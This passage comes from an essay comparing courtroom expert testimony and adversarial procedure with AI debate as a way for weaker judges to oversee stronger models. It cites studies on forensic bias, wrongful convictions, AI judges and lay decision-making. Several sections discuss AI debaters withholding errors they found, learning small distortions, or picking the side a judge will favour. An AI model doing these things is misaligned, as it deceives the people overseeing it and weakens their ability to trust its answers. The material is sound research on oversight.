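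How much the decider learns therefore depends on how much a lie hurts the party who tells it. In Vaccari's model, the parties reveal everything if lying is impossible. If lying does them no harm and their interests conflict, their statements carry no information. The earlier version, *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), returns to Shin's comparison of procedures and shows that inquisitorial procedure can do better than adversarial procedure when parties can distort evidence at some harm to themselves. Shin had himself doubted how often evidence is fully verifiable, so this finding limits where his result applies more than it refutes it.

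The order in which advisers speak may help. According to Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations*, only one arrangement of biased advisers lets a decision-maker reach the right answer without anyone spending resources on lies, resists collusion and avoids needless complexity. That arrangement is adversarial, and the advisers speak one after the other.

### Hidden facts in the laboratory

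The economist Gordon Tullock had argued since the 1970s that adversarial procedure wastes money on duplicate work and misleading evidence. Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek compared it with inquisitorial procedure in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. Each dispute involved a decisive hidden fact, and the researchers tested whether the proceedings revealed it. They also varied who knew what.

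Adversarial procedure did better than inquisitorial procedure when what one side knew was correlated with what the other knew, but worse when only one side knew the hidden fact.

Both results fit Milgrom and Roberts's reasoning. An opponent who knows nothing about the blood test in Keller's file can't present it and probably won't think to ask about it, and Keller's lawyers won't volunteer it if it hurts her. An opponent who knows part of the story can ask about the rest. So the experiment supports asking what each side knows more than it supports preferring one procedure everywhere.

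*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000), by two of the researchers, uses their data to test Shin's prediction about the cases in which the fact never came out. If Shin is right, deciders should treat those cases in systematically different ways under the two procedures, because a party's silence is evidence in a way that an investigator's failure to find anything is not.

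Few other experiments have compared the two systems. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier papers, two of them by Block and Parker's group. All four took the disputes as given and ignored settlement, deterrence and the cost of trials. Those gaps matter more to a justice ministry than to an AI developer. For a developer, the greater weakness is that a hidden fact is much simpler than a disagreement between toxicologists. A decider can recognise the fact once somebody reveals it, whereas experiments with lay deciders and competing experts have to test whether people can recognise the better argument.

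### Which conditions AI debaters would meet

AI debate is zero-sum, so it meets the condition of opposed interests if training produces debaters that attack each other's errors. Developers could test this by planting an error in one debater's case, confirming that the other debater can find it when asked privately, and counting how often it raises the error in the debate. A debater that finds the error but doesn't raise it is not behaving like the injured party in Milgrom and Roberts's model, who would point it out.

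In self-play, both debaters have the same knowledge, so the remaining question is whether the model knows more than the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a finding by Elasky and colleagues that when debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate helps only if they classify answers better than the judge does. Developers can measure this by giving the debaters and the judge the same questions separately before assigning sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes a related check in which researchers recorded each model's beliefs before the debate and could then see whether the winner had defended its own view. However, a model that knows the answer may still be unable to prove it, as obfuscated arguments show.

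AI debate differs most from the favourable models in its lack of unforgeable evidence. Apart from verified quotations, debaters can say anything, and a false sentence hurts a debater's chance of winning only if the opponent exposes it and the judge agrees. The penalty for lying therefore depends on the judge whom the debate is supposed to help. Researchers could estimate this penalty by inserting false claims of different sizes into otherwise identical debates and recording how much each one lowers the debater's chance of winning. If small distortions don't lower it, trained debaters will probably learn to use them all the time.

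A computer can produce statements easily, but a length limit discourages disclosure much as a fee would, because every fact a debater includes takes the place of another. Running the same debates with a longer limit would show whether debaters had left out decisive facts for lack of room.

The remaining condition concerns how the judge interprets a debater's silence, and it may be the easiest to overlook. Even for equally skilled debaters, some truths are easier to prove than others. If the question is whether a program contains a serious bug, the debater who says yes can point to the line, while the one who says no has nothing comparable to show. If a capable debater arguing yes names no specific bug, the judge should lean towards no, just as the court should find for the company when Keller's side proves nothing. To test whether judges do this, researchers could take questions with known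 answers, withhold the decisive evidence from one debater in a known share of debates, and tell the judge what that share is. They could then calculate the correct response to silence and compare it with the verdicts.

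## Whether payment slants experts, and what happens when the sides are unequal

Economic models of exaggeration, such as Emons and Fluet's, assume that a party knows the truth and decides how much to exaggerate. Experts may not do this. An expert who sincerely believes the client's view isn't exaggerating, whether they adopted that view after being hired or already held it.

### Three reasons an expert agrees with the client

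The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on an American law blog, distinguishes three kinds of slant. In Ruth Keller's case, Dr Brandt might support the company because of any of them:

- *Selection*. Brandt has always distrusted studies of rats, and the company's lawyers went looking for a toxicologist who did.
- *Drift*. Brandt had no firm view at first, but reads the file as a member of the company's team and gives its evidence the benefit of the doubt.
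- *Deliberate shading*. Brandt thinks the solvent probably harmed Keller and testifies otherwise for the fee.

The remedy depends on the source of the slant. Cross-examiners have the most material when an expert's notes or earlier papers contradict the testimony, which is most likely when the expert has shaded it deliberately. A sincere witness has no secret to expose. If the court appointed Brandt instead, no client would influence the opinion, but Brandt would still distrust studies of rats.

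Court records can't easily separate these causes. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe real cases in which opposing experts used the same tests to assess each sex offender and tended to give scores that suited their own side. Selection alone could explain this, so researchers had to assign experts to sides at random to rule it out.

### The same files for two employers

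For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They offered the experts free training on two tests used to judge how dangerous an offender is, and in return the experts agreed to come back and score case files for what they thought was a state agency. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* gives the details. The experts came from 15 states and earned $100 a file. A lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth, about an offender with few psychopathic traits. Only four experts guessed that the job wasn't real.

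One test was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits with a maximum score of 40. On average, the prosecution's experts scored all three offenders about three points higher than the defence's experts did. The gap was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference between the sides.

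A court sees one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. In 29 per cent of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap less than 3 per cent of the time. In research settings, two experts scoring the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time.

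The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed bias. When the researchers later sent the participants their scores, most thought other experts were the biased ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

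Random assignment rules out selection. Drift seems a better explanation than deliberate shading, because the fee was the same whatever score an expert gave, though some may have hoped for more work. For the same reason, the experiment measures the effect of belonging to a side more than the effect of money. It had no experts working for a court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts shifted their scores, the defence's did, or both. The effects might be larger in real cases, since a 15-minute talk is much less than the months of teamwork that Langbein complained about. They might also be smaller, if expecting cross-examination makes experts careful.

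Later results are more mixed. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave a summary of a child sexual abuse case to 159 people in Germany who knew how to assess a witness's credibility, about half of them students, and asked them to imagine working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The role did not significantly affect how credible they rated the allegation, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against it more than those working for the alleged victim did. Half used a structured method for comparing hypotheses, which did not significantly reduce the slant. A toxicologist who reaches a fair conclusion could still mislead a jury by dwelling on one side's studies.

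Some experts also select themselves before a lawyer contacts them, although most don't. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in capital cases. Of these, 140 would work for either side or the court, and 42 would take no capital case at all. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Neal didn't test whether these differences in attitude would lead the psychologists to different conclusions about a defendant.

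### Who works for which side, and at what price

The best recent figures on experts' clients and fees come from lawsuits in which shareholders jointly claim that a company misled them. Each side usually hires economists to argue about whether the alleged false statement affected the share price. *Expert Asymmetry* (Callister, Granato and Pang, 2026) covers about a decade of these cases. In a summary of the work, Callister and colleagues report 1,289 expert appearances. Of the 140 experts who appeared at least twice, 89 per cent always worked for the same side, either shareholders or companies.

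Some of this would happen by chance, since an expert who takes two jobs at random has an even chance of working for the same side both times. But chance can't explain the busiest experts' records. One appeared for shareholders 75 times, and the consulting firm Cornerstone appeared 181 times for companies and never for shareholders. The figures don't show why. Economists might specialise because of views they formed long ago, or they might gradually adopt the views of regular clients. They might also avoid changing sides because they would have to explain their earlier testimony to an opposing lawyer.

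The companies' economists charged an average of $1,149 an hour, 37 per cent more than the shareholders' economists, who charged $839. The companies' economists were also more likely to have doctorates and to have earned them at highly ranked universities.

Callister and colleagues explain the gap by the way lawyers earn their money. The shareholders' law firm gets nothing if it loses and roughly a quarter of any settlement. It pays the experts in advance and recovers the cost only if there is a settlement. Suppose that another $100,000 spent on experts would shift the expected payout by $150,000, and that the case has an even chance of settling. The company would come out $50,000 ahead by spending the money. The law firm would expect to lose $50,000 in unrecovered costs and to gain a quarter of $150,000, or $37,500, so it would keep the money. (Companies usually have insurance against these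 claims, but insurers raise their premiums after a payout.)

The argument applies to any case in which one side's lawyers work for a share of the award, as Keller's probably do. Callister and colleagues think better contracts could close the gap in some individual claims but probably not in class actions. They also want judges to appoint more experts themselves. Sergio Campos, who reviewed the study for the legal website Jotwell, was unsure that this is necessary, because there may be other ways to align the lawyers' interests with their clients'.

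An economist with higher fees and stronger credentials may be right more often, or may only impress juries more. We can't tell from the data how many cases ended differently because one side had such an economist.

### When nobody contests the science

Criminal defendants often have no expert. DNA tests have cleared more than two hundred people convicted in American courts. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, reviewed transcripts from these people's trials and found 137 trials, nearly all for sexual assault, in which forensic analysts had testified for the prosecution. In 82 of them, or 60 per cent, an analyst drew conclusions that misstated the data or had no data to support them. The 72 analysts who did so worked for 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states.

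Many of the errors were simple. The analyst at Gary Dotson's rape trial testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11 per cent of white people have. But the victim also had type B blood, and the sample contained her fluids too, so all the type B material could have come from her and the test couldn't exclude any man. In Perry Mitchell's case, the analyst should have said that 35 per cent of men could have left the semen, but halved the figure to 17.5 per cent, although the blood types are equally common in both sexes. Another analyst said that about 5 per cent of people had hair of a certain reddish-yellow colour, but nobody had collected data on how common it was.

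An opposing expert could have pointed these errors out, but defence lawyers called experts in only 19 of the trials. The lawyers seldom objected to the invalid testimony and rarely questioned the analysts effectively. Garrett and Neufeld don't blame only the lawyers, since courts often refused to pay for a defence expert. In one case a lawyer did object to a false statistic, but the judge left the matter to the jury.

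The defence experts who did appear testified accurately and often identified the analysts' mistakes, but this didn't always prevent a conviction. Gerald Davis's expert, who earned $100, told the jury that the semen could not have come from Davis. The state's analyst explained away the mismatch by blaming bacteria, and West Virginia's highest court let the conviction stand.

These trials can't show how effective defence experts are in general, because they all ended in wrongful convictions. If an expert exposed an analyst's mistake and the jury acquitted, the trial isn't in the sample. Garrett and Neufeld also say they can't tell how common invalid testimony is, or whether it caused the convictions, since there was almost always other evidence. Both had represented some of the people in the study, but they put the transcripts online for others to check.

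The study draws no conclusions about what the analysts were thinking, but a court did in one case. It threw out Curtis McCarty's conviction in 2005 because the analyst, Joyce Gilchrist, had altered and fabricated laboratory reports. Most of the analysts in the study worked for police or other law-enforcement laboratories, so an expert can have a side without being paid by the case.

Lawyers could also make sound testimony misleading. The analyst in Drew Whitley's case said that she couldn't say the hairs from the crime scene were his. The prosecutor told the jury that the analyst had "no doubt" they were. When Whitley's lawyer demanded a new trial, the judge couldn't remember exactly what the analyst had said and told the jurors to rely on their own memories. A judge in an AI debate can easily catch this kind of misquotation by checking the transcript.

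The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), which Congress had requested, concluded that the legal system was "ill-equipped to correct the problems of the forensic science community". It said DNA analysis was the only method that rigorous research had shown could consistently and with high certainty link evidence to a particular person. The committee wanted an independent federal institute to lead research and enforce standards. Its co-chair Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, said in the National Academies' *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* that review by judges would not by itself cure the field's weaknesses.

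Giving every defendant an expert would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would have helped Dotson, because any competent specialist knew what was wrong with the 11 per cent. For hair evidence, a defence expert could have said that the 5 per cent had no basis, but could not have supplied the right number, because finding it took research outside the courtroom.

### Strong and weak advocates before AI judges

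Michael and colleagues argue that AI debate removes inequalities like these because a single model can argue both sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) suggests what happens when the two advocates are different models.

The study used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In each, at least one judge had disagreed with the others. Four AI models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, with instructions to be honest and stick to the facts provided. Twenty versions of AI judges then read the facts and one argument from each side, and chose a winner. The models were assigned to parties at random, so each would win about half the time before a judge who decided purely on the merits.

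No judge did that. In an average pairing of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time. The table gives some results from the version in which the advocates did not see the real lawyers' arguments.

| AI judge | Wins for the stronger advocate, average pairing | Wins for the strongest advocate against the weakest | Verdicts that changed when the order of the parties was reversed |
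|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 60% | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

If one advocate wins 70 per cent of the time, swapping the two advocates would change which party won in at least 40 per cent of cases. When the merits decide a case, the same party wins whichever advocate it has, so each advocate wins from one side and loses from the other. To reach 70 per cent overall, the stronger advocate has to win from both sides in at least 40 per cent of cases, even if it wins from one side in all the rest. At 90 per cent, swapping them would change the winning party in at least 80 per cent of cases.

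Suttle and Lillis chose cases on which experienced judges had disagreed, because they wanted questions that argument could reasonably affect. These cases had no agreed right answers, so a change of winner doesn't show that either verdict was wrong, and the study could measure only how persuadable the judges were. A judge should change its mind if the stronger advocate notices a legal point that the weaker one missed, and there is some evidence that this happened. When a model argued against a copy of itself that had also seen the real lawyers' arguments, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin.

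Other results suggest that the AI judges also responded to something besides legal substance. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall. But the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

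Low persuadability isn't a sign of good judgement, because a judge who tossed a coin would score zero for persuadability. GPT-5 nano looks hard to sway, but it reversed more than half of its verdicts when the same arguments appeared in the opposite order.

### Equal models, unequal sides

Using one model for both debaters would prevent the mismatches that Suttle and Lillis created, but it wouldn't make the two positions equally easy to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model argues better for positions that match its own beliefs.

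The researchers first asked four models 300 questions without factual answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered each question several times, and again with the question reworded. The researchers kept the 145 questions that all four models answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other from both sides, in three turns of about 200 words each, before a less capable AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own answers.

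Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But if belief helps a debater, it will also help a model that sincerely believes something false. Another possible explanation is that the judge agreed with the debaters from the start. When both debaters wrote their turns at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a question favoured the same answer about 85 per cent of the time, even though the debaters and their sides changed. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own views played a large part. When another AI model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. So the models seem to have won when defending their beliefs, without arguing better for them.

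In either case, two copies of a model would not be evenly matched. If the model and the judge have both learned that a solvent is harmless, the copy defending Keller starts at a disadvantage, however skilled it is. The copies also share gaps in their knowledge. If both had learned the invented figure for reddish-yellow hair, neither would challenge it.

Letting debaters choose their own sides may not help as much as the 2018 proposal suggests. Carro and colleagues asked all four models which answer they wanted to defend, after describing a judge who would probably disagree with them, such as a vindictive person. The models often chose the answer the judge would like. Without that description, they rarely abandoned their own view. This resembles deliberate shading more than unintentional drift, and training that rewards winning might strengthen it.

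Debaters who went second also had an advantage when they could read their opponent's latest argument before replying. They won far more often than expected by chance in all but one of the match-ups. Having both debaters write at the same time removes this advantage but slows the exchange.

### How to tell whether the sides are evenly matched

Carro and colleagues have each debater argue both positions, and treat a win rate of 50 per cent as parity. This is a sensible way to compare two different models, but it is uninformative in self-play, because a model that argues both sides equally often against a copy of itself will win half the time however lopsided the questions are.

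A better test would use pairs of questions with opposite answers. Researchers could write two versions of Keller's file that differ only in one blood test, which shows a great deal of solvent in the first version and none in the second. Keller's debater is right in the first version, and the company's debater is right in the second. If Keller's debater wins 90 per cent of the time when it is right, and the company's debater wins only 60 per cent of the time when it is right, the sides are not evenly matched, even though the same model argues both. Nobody can rerun a real trial with the facts changed, but researchers can easily run one debate about a program with a bug and another about the same program without it.

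Researchers would also have to separate the questions that the model gets right on its own from those it gets wrong. Suppose they hold debates on 200 questions with known answers. On its own, the model gets 150 of them right, and the true side wins 80 per cent of the debates on those questions. The model gets the other 50 wrong, and the true side wins only 40 per cent of those debates. The judge therefore reaches the correct verdict on 140 of the 200 questions, or 70 per cent, but does worse than chance on the 50 that the model gets wrong, where people most need a check on it.

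## Whether lay people can tell which expert is right

Even if two experts are honest and evenly matched, someone still has to choose between them. The case for adversarial procedure assumes that jurors can follow one expert's attack on another and give it about the weight it deserves. Saks reports that lawyers have long feared that jurors give experts too much weight. An opposing expert should reduce that weight, but this only helps if jurors mostly discount the testimony that is wrong.

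Suppose 100 jurors hear Dr Adams testify that the solvent caused Ruth Keller's illness. Either her study is sound and her conclusion true, or her study is flawed and her conclusion false. The table gives invented figures for how many jurors believe her before and after Dr Brandt replies for the company.

| | Believe Adams if her study is sound | Believe Adams if it is flawed | Correct judgements if half of such studies are flawed |
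|---|---|---|---|
| Adams testifies alone | 80 | 70 | 55% |
| Brandt's reply causes general doubt | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Brandt's reply causes discernment | 80 | 40 | 70% |

An opposing expert may create *general doubt*, which lowers belief in sound and flawed testimony alike, or *discernment*, which lowers belief mainly in flawed testimony. General doubt makes jurors more accurate only if most of the testimony is flawed. If three quarters of it were flawed, correct judgements would rise from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent, but if only a quarter were, they would fall from 67.5 to 57.5 per cent. So an experiment that adds an opposing expert and counts verdicts can show whether jurors became more discerning only if it also varies whether the first expert is right.

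### Five kinds of evidence

Philosophers call the question of how a layperson can rationally decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe the *novice–expert problem*. It goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether one man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. His novice has no opinion on the subject that she would trust, and no time to become an expert, but she may still have five kinds of evidence:

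1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' assessments of the two, including their degrees and accreditation
4. signs of interest or bias
5. the experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people can't judge it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. Someone who sees a forecaster get many such predictions right can conclude that the forecaster knows something, without learning any astronomy. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working. But Goldman acknowledges that jurors can't investigate the witnesses' records themselves. In Keller's case there may be no useful record, since trials provide no independent way to check which expert was right.

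Evidence of bias is easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This would help a juror choose between a paid expert and an unpaid one, but in most trials each side pays its own expert. Similarly, credentials don't help a juror choose between two well-qualified experts like Adams and Brandt.

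Agreement among experts is worth less than it looks if some of them are copying others. Goldman shows this with a standard rule for updating beliefs. Let H be the claim that the solvent damages kidneys, and let X and Y be two toxicologists who believe it. To get the new odds on H, a juror multiplies the old odds by

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

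Suppose expert X would believe a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. X's belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should move a juror from even odds to 80 per cent. If a second expert, Y, is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently, the odds increase by another factor of 4, and the juror should move to about 94 per cent. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds nothing and the juror should stay at 80 per cent. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time but is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. It adds evidence only if Y might have caught X's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or looking for holes in X's reasoning.

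In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. This dispute seldom matters for jurors because, as Langbein complained, they usually hear one expert on each side, regardless of how the rest of the field divides.

### What a good rebuttal shows

That leaves the arguments, which are most of what a trial or debate provides. Goldman divides an expert's statements into *exoteric* ones, which a novice can check, and *esoteric* ones, which a novice can't. Keller's jurors can check whether Adams has contradicted her own report, but not whether human kidneys handle the solvent as rats' kidneys do. Even if both experts agreed that the two do, the jurors might not know how strongly this supports Adams's conclusion.

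A juror who can check the premises, and can see how well they support the conclusion, has what Goldman calls *direct* justification for believing it. Few jurors will have this on an esoteric question. Goldman thinks they may have *indirect* justification instead, by reasoning from the experts' performance:

1. Adams has an answer to every point Brandt makes, and Brandt has no answer to hers.
2. The best explanation is that Adams knows more about the subject.
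3. Whoever knows more is more likely to be right.

Goldman says this is real but inconclusive evidence. The second step fails if Brandt has a good answer that would take an hour to explain, or if Adams is simply more practised. The third fails if Adams knows the subject well and is using that knowledge to defend a false claim. The first step also has a problem, because the juror can see that Adams had an answer each time but can't tell whether the answers were any good.

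Speed and fluency are even weaker signs. A quick reply may mean an expert has already thought about the objection, but Goldman notes that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also look well informed. The more a contest rewards winning, the more reason participants have to learn to look well informed, and the less a juror can infer from that appearance. Training AI debaters against a judge would reward the same skill.

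Goldman's verdict is "decidedly mixed, a cause for neither elation nor gloom". He shows that a novice can sometimes have good reasons for preferring one expert, but jurors are least likely to have the best kind of evidence he describes.

### Brewer's coin toss

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer was more sceptical. In a 1998 article, whose argument Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, sets out, he considered four ways in which a judge or juror without scientific training could choose between experts:

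- *Second-guess the science.* This takes the expertise that the person lacks.
- *Look for general failures of reasoning, such as self-contradiction.* Only a small share of an expert's mistakes will be obvious enough for a layperson to notice. Misused statistics usually won't be.
- *Judge by demeanour.* There is no reason to think that a persuasive manner goes with having good evidence. Goldman adds, citing Brewer, that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems.
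- *Compare credentials.* A layperson needs some way to know which credentials matter, and asking other experts raises the question of which experts to ask. Even if she can solve that, the two sides' experts often have about equally good ones.

Brewer concluded that when sincere experts with similar credentials disagree, a non-expert choosing between them will on average do no better than a coin toss. He thought this threatened the legitimacy of verdicts as well as their accuracy. If a jury tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red, we would reject the verdict even if it happened to be correct. He thought a scientific finding by people who can't follow the science has the same defect. He said such findings lack *intellectual due process*, and proposed that whoever decides these cases should have scientific training as well as legal authority.

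Replacing jurors with ordinary judges wouldn't meet this requirement. When the *Daubert* case went back to a lower appeals court in 1995, that court described judges as "certainly no match for any of the witnesses" (quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*), but it still had to settle disputes between respected scientists on questions without a scientific consensus. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) accepts that federal judges are unusually accomplished, but calls their supposed cognitive superiority "at best, exaggerated".

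Dillon accepts most of Brewer's diagnosis but argues that, although no judge can learn every science, a court could employ people who between them know the ones that come up most. Dillon proposes an office of scientists inside the federal judiciary, who would decide scientific questions before trial and testify during it. This would help with Brewer's problem, but it gives up on lay people choosing between experts and raises again the question of who would check the office's scientists.

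Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, also thinks that judges and jurors are incompetent to decide expert questions. He would have them infer the answer from what the relevant community of experts believes. For example, a juror would decide what toxicologists believe instead of answering a question about kidneys directly, and would have a better chance of being right. The rule is less useful where toxicologists disagree or have never studied the question.

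Ribeiro replies more directly in *No Need to Toss a Coin*. He agrees that no criterion or set of criteria lets a non-expert decide rationally in every conflict between experts. But he thinks it is a mistake to look for one, because what makes testimony reliable depends on the kind of testimony.

Jurors can understand some expert evidence. Any juror could have understood the mistake in the blood evidence against Gary Dotson, for example, once somebody pointed it out. Brewer's comparison to a coin toss applies to disputes in which everything that matters is esoteric. Experiments are needed to find out how many disputes are like that and how well lay people judge the others.

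### Two experts who had seen the answer

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, tested this with questions that have known answers. They gave 324 people enrolled in undergraduate classes maths problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Participants gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank at no cost.

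A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the researchers picked two participants at random before each problem, showed them the answer, and had each tell the rest "a" or "b". One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew that the two were adversaries but not which one gained when they answered correctly. The experts sat behind partitions and were replaced after each problem, so the listeners couldn't judge them by manner or reputation.

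The researchers then changed the rules in several ways:

- *Fines.* An expert who lied lost $15, $5 or $1.
- *Verification.* The experimenters replaced false statements with true ones before the listeners received them, either always or when a die landed on 1, 2 or 3. In some versions, experts whose lies were caught also paid $1 or $2.
- *Reasons.* Each expert had three turns to argue for an answer and respond to the other, choosing from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or writing new ones. The listeners then read a transcript.

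*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) used the same experiments to compare listeners with SAT maths scores of 680 or more ("stronger" in the table) with those who scored 660 or less ("weaker"). It also compared easy problems, which more than half of the control group got right, with hard ones, which fewer than half got right. The table combines results from both papers. For every cent of average earnings, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by two percentage points.

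| Condition | Change in chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone | Weaker listeners' earnings per problem | Stronger listeners' earnings | Earnings on easy problems | Earnings on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | – | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Two opposed experts only | +14 points | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| $15 fine for lying | +56 points | $0.35 | $0.36 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
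| $1 fine for lying | +51 points | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| Certain verification | +54 points | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.45 | $0.38 |
| 50% chance of verification | +23 points | $0.32 | $0.29 | $0.50 | −$0.09 |
| 50% chance of verification, $1 fine if caught | +46 points | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.35 | $0.43 |
| Exchange of reasons, free of charge | +44 points | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |

These estimates come from statistical models that adjust for differences between the groups, which is why one exceeds the 50-cent maximum payment.

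In their 2008 abstract, Boudreau and McCubbins say that competition alone let people improve their decisions, but their figures give this only mixed support. The 14-point gain was on the edge of statistical significance, and earnings were not significantly higher than in the control group. The benefit came from problems on which both experts gave the same true answer, which made listeners 37 points more likely to be right. Listeners seem to have assumed that adversaries who agree must be telling the truth. This assumption was usually correct, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice. But when the researchers accounted for cases where the experts agreed, competition had no significant effect. So there is little sign that people could tell which expert to believe when the two disagreed and gave no reasons, as Brewer would expect when listeners have only two letters to go on.

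Fines worked mainly by changing what the experts said. Under a $15 fine, both experts were always better off telling the truth, so listeners could believe whatever they heard. The $1 fine worked almost as well, even though an expert could still profit from a successful lie. Each fine raised the rate of truth-telling by over 40 percentage points compared with competition alone. Guaranteed verification had a similar effect on listeners because every statement that reached them was true. Listeners needed no discernment in these cases because somebody already knew the answer and could punish or correct every lie, but a court has nobody who can do this.

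A 50 per cent chance of verification, with no fine, did not make the experts significantly more truthful. On hard problems, listeners in this condition lost money on average. They may have trusted statements that nobody had checked.

The condition in which the experts exchanged reasons is the most like a trial or a debate, and it is the best test of whether listeners can tell which expert is right. The expert paid for right answers always told the truth and the other always lied, so the listeners heard conflicting advice every time. They were still 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. This is a clear exception to the idea that lay people choosing between experts might as well toss a coin, though these listeners were not complete novices, since they had all studied some maths.

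The gain was mostly on easy problems. On hard ones, people who read the arguments earned 12 cents a problem, about the same as the 13 cents they earned from two bare statements and more than the 2 cents they earned alone. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were either too difficult for most people to follow or turned into accusations of lying. Goldman's distinction would explain this, since an argument lets listeners check the answer directly when the problem is easy but leaves them to judge the experts by their performance when it is hard.

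### Did weaker listeners catch up?

Competition alone didn't help the weaker listeners catch up with the stronger ones. The weaker listeners earned 7 cents a problem, compared with 9 cents for similar people working alone. The stronger listeners earned 19 cents, compared with 16. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the 12-cent gap between weaker and stronger listeners was.

Boudreau and McCubbins report that fines, verification and the exchange of reasons all closed the earnings gap between stronger and weaker listeners. This is convincing for the larger fines, where the two groups earned almost the same, but less so for reasons. When experts could give reasons free of charge, the gap was 7 cents, the same as among people working alone. When experts had to pay $1 for each turn, it was 11 cents, nearly as large as under competition alone. The researchers counted these gaps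 as closed because they were not statistically significant, but the estimates were also less precise. When experts had to pay, the data were consistent with anything from a 2-cent lead for the weaker listeners to a 24-cent lead for the stronger ones.

A safer conclusion is that reasons helped both groups. Weaker listeners earned 24 to 27 cents when they could read an argument, far more than they earned without one and more than stronger listeners earned working alone. So when the problem was fairly easy, people who couldn't solve it could often still recognise the better solution, which is what judges in AI debate must do.

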